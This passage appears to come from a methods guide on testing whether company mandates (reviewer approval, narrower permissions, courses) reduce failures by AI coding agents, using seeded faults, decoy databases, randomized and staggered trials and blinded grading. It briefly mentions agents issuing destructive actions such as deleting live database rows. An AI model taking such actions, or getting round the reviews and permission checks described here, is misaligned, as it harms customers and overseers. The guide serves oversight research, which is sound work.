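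### Measuring detection with seeded faults

With seeded faults, the company doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong. If p₀ is the share of faults that the control group catches and p₁ the share that the treated group catches, another of Cundill and Alexander's formulas gives

faults per group = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

For a rise from 40% to 55%, that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 faults in each group.

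Engineers in the same team share habits and often reviewers, so the company learns less from ten faults in one team than from one fault in each of ten teams. It should therefore spread the faults across many teams, with only a few in each. Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of faults per team and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a team are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the company needs 170 × 1.3 = 221 faults per group with four faults per team, and 170 × 4.9 = 833 with 40 faults per team.

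Testing three measures against one control group also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this and raises the number of faults needed to about 295 per group. Four faults in each of 100 teams would give 400, which leaves some margin for problems.

The choice of faults can decide the result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8% of the hidden faults in one task and 75% in another, so a group that happened to get easier faults would appear much more careful. Each fault should therefore go to all four groups equally often. The hospital trial of phishing training by Ho and colleagues is a useful model, because the choice of test email affected its results far more than the training did.

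The mix of faults also affects the result. Narrower permissions will win easily if every fault is a forbidden deletion, but will seem useless if every fault is a subtle error in ordinary code. The company should draw up the list of faults from its own past failures and near misses, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, before anyone knows which group each team is in.

Planting faults in real work is risky unless the company takes precautions:

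- For a dangerous command, the agent's request should point to a decoy database with the same permission settings as the real one. The system then has a fair chance to refuse it, and approving it destroys nothing.
- For faulty code, the software should attach a hidden tag to the change and refuse to release anything that carries it. Two people should test this block before the first fault goes in.
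- One named person should keep a list of every fault and confirm its removal within a day.
- Nobody should plant faults during an outage or in systems where a delay could hurt someone.

The company should tell engineers that it will plant faults but not when, and should promise that managers will see results only for whole groups. Without that promise, the test becomes a way to identify careless employees, and engineers would have good reason to warn one another about the faults.

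Anyone who reports a planted fault needs to hear at once that it was harmless, or they will waste hours investigating it. Those who miss one should hear only at the end of the test, because earlier feedback could train them and raise detection in every group, including the control group. Leaving a few teams in each group without planted faults would show whether planting them changes how people handle real work.

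### Checking that seeded faults predict real failures

If detection rises from 40% to 55%, the share of faults that escape falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%. Real failures would also fall by a quarter if they all had to pass through the same check and were as easy to spot as the planted faults. But confirming that directly would take nearly 400 serious failures, so one company can't do it alone. Several companies could combine their results if they used the same definitions.

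A single company can make weaker checks. It can take past failures that got through review, change the details, and plant them for reviewers to find. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, the test is probably too easy, or people are more alert than they were when the failures happened. The company can also check whether teams that miss more planted faults have more near misses. Such a link would be encouraging, but inexperience could cause both, so a course that helps teams catch more planted faults might not reduce their near misses.

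The most relevant check is to compare the measures. If the review group catches the most planted faults but no fewer dangerous actions reach its last automatic block than in the other groups, reviewers have probably learned to recognise planted faults. The company should then rely on the count of blocked actions, because those actions come from real work.

### Choosing a design

Three designs are realistic. In a randomized trial, randomly chosen teams get the mandate and the others go without it for the whole period. In a staggered rollout, all teams eventually get the mandate, but in random order. In an interrupted time series, researchers track failures for many months before and after the mandate starts, and compare the change with that in a group that did not get it.

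| Design | What it needs | If the measure spills over to other teams | If the model changes midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Managers willing to leave some teams out until the end | The groups become more alike and the effect looks too small | All groups change together, so the comparison stays fair |
| Staggered rollout | A fixed schedule and several months between steps | Waiting teams start to change early | The comparison stays fair while some teams are still waiting |
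| Interrupted time series | Long, consistent records and a similar group elsewhere | The comparison group may improve too | The change may look like an effect of the mandate |

Random assignment is the best choice for the company with 400 teams because the company can compare all three measures at once. Before assigning teams, the company should sort them by the kind of system they run and their past failures, so that the groups being compared get similar shares of the dangerous work.

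The company should randomise whole teams rather than individual engineers. An engineer who has taken the course will talk about it with teammates, and Rutterford and colleagues give this kind of contamination as a reason to randomise groups. If several teams share reviewers, the company should treat those teams as one unit, even though having fewer units makes the test less precise.

Spillover can also make a measure look more effective than it is. Suppose the review group borrows senior engineers from control teams to approve its changes. The control teams then have less help with their own work and may have more failures. The company can limit this by having each group supply its own reviewers and recording how many hours people spend reviewing for other groups.

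Participants may also refuse to stay in their assigned group. In an experiment, METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that developers submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR concluded that its results were unreliable. A trial of a mandate could have the same problem if engineers chose which work to enter, since they might leave out work that would need a slow approval. Assigning whole teams and taking all their work from company records would prevent most of this.

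### Staggered rollout

Researchers call a rollout staggered in random order a stepped wedge trial, because a chart of who has the measure looks like a staircase. The company might start 100 teams in each of months 3, 6, 9 and 12. In month 7, 200 teams would have the measure and 200 would still be waiting, so analysts could compare the two groups. The Louisville police trial used the same approach with only eight divisions.

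*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a "vertical" comparison. A "horizontal" comparison compares the same teams' results before and after the mandate starts. The difference also reflects anything else that changed over time, such as a new model, so analysts must at least adjust for calendar time. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* examined ten completed analyses. Only six reported how the outcome had changed over time, which helps show whether adjustment was needed, and one did not adjust for time at all.

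In two hospital trials in Melbourne, Haines, Bowles and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services*, withdrew weekend physiotherapy, social work and similar services from 12 wards in random order, then introduced a redesigned service on the same wards, apart from one that had closed. Patients stayed an estimated 1.3 days longer after the withdrawal and 1.6 days longer after the new service began. In both trials, the later arrangement looked worse, even after adjustment for time. Haines and colleagues suggest that staff may have needed time to adapt to each change. A company testing a mandate could exclude the first month after each team starts it, if it decides to do so in advance.

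The steps must also be far enough apart. In the Copilot experiments, some teams at the manufacturer got access only six weeks before others, which left little time to compare them. Microsoft ended its experiment after eight months because developers in the control group had heard about AI tools and were asking for access.

Managers can reduce early changes among waiting teams by not announcing the order in which teams will start. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure* describes the plan for a trial of a device that measures blood pressure in pregnancy. Each area learned its starting date only two months ahead, which left time to arrange training. The researchers also arranged the random order so that areas with more emergencies did not tend to start earlier or later than the rest.

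Under the same plan, the researchers needed 6,300 events for a 99% chance of detecting a 25% fall. The formula for independent events in two equal groups gives about 900. Because a staggered rollout needs so many events, it is better suited to near misses and seeded faults than to serious failures.

### When everyone already has the mandate

A company that has already imposed the rule everywhere may have to rely on an interrupted time series. It could use a similar division or a partner company without the rule as the comparison.

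Without a comparison group, a background trend can easily be mistaken for an effect of the mandate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, between early 2024 and June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their original level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. A company that introduced a review rule during that period and saw comments fall by half might conclude that the rule had made reviewers careless, even though comments were falling by similar amounts elsewhere.

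He et al. faced this difficulty when they studied the company that had ordered its engineers to double their output. Everyone received the order on the same date, so the researchers could not separate its direct effect from the effects of anything else that changed then. Developers had started using AI at different times, so the researchers instead compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their estimates of the average effect of AI use still ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

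Three new models also came out during the study. The company's records did not show which model each developer was using, and after the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI. A company planning a test should record the model version for every agent action. It can also repeat a check that He and colleagues used, which was to pretend that a model came out in a month without a release. If the method shows a clear "effect" in such a month, it is measuring something other than a model release.

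### Grading failures and fixing the analysis

Someone has to decide which incidents count as serious and agent-related, and Amazon's disputes with the press show how much can depend on that decision. If the people who ordered the mandate decide, they may be tempted to blame awkward cases on ordinary user error.

The graders should therefore not know which group an incident came from. A clerk can remove team names and any mention of the course, the approval or the role from each incident description, then give it to two graders who work separately. A third can settle disagreements. The graders should see all production incidents, including those that nobody has labelled as AI-related. They will probably disagree on some of them. When two researchers on Dissanayake's team independently classified a sample of participants' messages and test code, they agreed on 75%.

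Anthropic's severity scale is a reasonable starting point. It runs from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to the whole company. Damage such as deleting rows from a live database scores 7. A second scale measures how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic had an AI model grade the actions, and a company could do the same for a first pass, as long as people check a sample from every group.

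Before the trial starts, the company should also choose its main outcome, definitions and method of analysis, and register the plan with someone who can't alter it. Otherwise analysts can keep making comparisons until one seems to show an effect. If they make 20 independent comparisons for a mandate that has no effect, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one result that is significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Copilot researchers registered their experiments only after the companies had run them, so readers can't check which outcomes they had planned to emphasise.

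Researchers may still have to change their plan, but readers can judge whether the changes matter if the researchers disclose them. Haines and colleagues, for example, listed three departures from their planned analysis and an outcome they dropped because they could not get the data.

### Delay, cost and when to stop

A mandate that prevents failures may still not justify the time it takes. Suppose each of the 100 teams in the review group makes 20 requests a week, and each request takes a reviewer six minutes. Reviews then take 200 hours a week, or about 10,400 hours a year. If the mandate cuts serious failures from six a year to three, preventing each failure takes nearly 3,500 hours of review. That may be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a customer database, but probably not to prevent a short interruption to an internal tool.

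The company should separately report how long engineers wait for approval, both typically and in the slowest 5% of cases, because the worst delays may come at night or during an outage. It should compare delays between the randomly assigned groups, not between AI-written and other changes, because AI-written changes may already be slower. A study by He and colleagues found that they took about 20% longer to get from first human review to release, after allowing for author, month and size.

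The company should also decide in advance what result would end the mandate. Suppose it decides that the smallest worthwhile benefit is a ten-point rise in the share of seeded faults caught. With 400 faults per group, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, so if the estimated benefit is zero, the company can rule out a ten-point improvement and drop the mandate. If the result is a clear improvement at an acceptable cost, it keeps the mandate and sets a date to review it again. An unclear result might justify one six-month extension, after which the mandate should lapse unless the evidence has improved. Otherwise, the mandate could continue indefinitely just because nobody had proved it useless.

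The company can also test a mandate by withdrawing it from a few teams at a time, in random order, as the Melbourne hospitals did with their weekend services. Haines and colleagues set limits beforehand on how much worse patients could do. For example, the share with an adverse event could rise by no more than two percentage points. Staff could still arrange weekend care for patients who met agreed criteria. The first trial did not show that patient outcomes stayed within those limits when the old service was withdrawn, but the second found that no service was at least as good as the new one.

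### Whether it is ethical to leave some teams out

A company can justify withholding a safeguard from some teams during a test, even though customers could suffer, if it doesn't know whether the safeguard works. In one of the largest phishing trials, the trained employees did worse than the rest, and a review rule can tire reviewers or delay the repair of an outage. A company that imposes an untested rule on every team is also experimenting on its customers, but has no way to learn the result.

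Researchers disagree about how uncertain a measure's benefit must be to justify a trial. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, describe staggered rollout as particularly relevant when people expect a measure to do more good than harm. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* is stricter, arguing that if the main reason for introducing a measure is to study it, delaying it for some groups is justified only when there is real uncertainty about the benefit. If the organisation wants the measure for its benefits and has to phase it in anyway, choosing the order at random is legitimate. Most companies introducing a practical course would be in this second position. If trainers can teach 20 teams a week, the last of the 400 will wait 20 weeks in any order, and a lottery is at least as fair as starting with the teams that complain most.

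The objection is much stronger for some system changes. If investigators find that a role needlessly lets agents delete customer data, the company should fix it for every team at once. An engineer can show in minutes that the fix works, so there is little uncertainty to justify a delay. The trial should test wider restrictions, which might prevent more failures but might also stop people from doing their jobs.

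The control group keeps its existing safeguards and the last automatic block behind them. Systems whose failure could injure someone should stay out of the trial. Customers have not agreed to take part, so someone outside the engineering department should monitor the number of serious failures and have the power to stop the trial. Under a simple stopping rule, the company should end the trial and extend the measure to everyone if the first eight serious failures all happen in the control group. If the two groups are the same size and the measure has no effect, the chance of that result is 1 in 256.

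### A version for a small firm

A firm with 30 engineers can't learn much from its own failure count, but it can run an exercise in an afternoon. Using fixed tasks prevents people from choosing which tasks to submit, and METR lists this approach among the alternatives to its own study design, which ran into problems.

Each engineer reviews eight pieces of an agent's work on a disposable system, four of which contain a planted fault. For half of the work, chosen at random, the engineer must first write down what the action could delete or break. With 30 engineers, that gives 60 faults with the extra step and 60 without it, which is roughly enough to detect an increase from 40% to 65% in the share of faults caught. The firm would miss smaller effects, but those may not justify slowing everyone down.

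Engineers who have done the extra step once may keep doing it in their heads, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. The firm can check for this by looking only at the first piece of work each person reviewed, though 30 results would be only weak evidence. Everyone will also be more alert than usual, so the firm should use the difference between the two conditions, not the overall score. Repeating the exercise three months later with new faults would show whether the difference lasts.

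For permissions, the firm needs no statistics, only an attempted deletion of a decoy database under every role, repeated whenever someone changes a role.

### What an outsider should ask to see

A customer, insurer or regulator who hears that a mandate has worked should ask for at least these:

- the definition of a failure, and the date on which the company wrote it down
- monthly counts of failures and agent actions for at least a year before the mandate and for the whole period since
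- the same counts for comparable teams without the measure, and how the company chose those teams
- how often people did what the mandate required, based on observation or seeded faults and not on signatures
- the dates of new models, changes to permissions and other remedies introduced in the same period
- the hours and delays the measure cost, and the result that would lead the company to drop it

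Few companies will have all of this. An outsider who can ask only one question should ask how many failures the comparable teams had over the same months.
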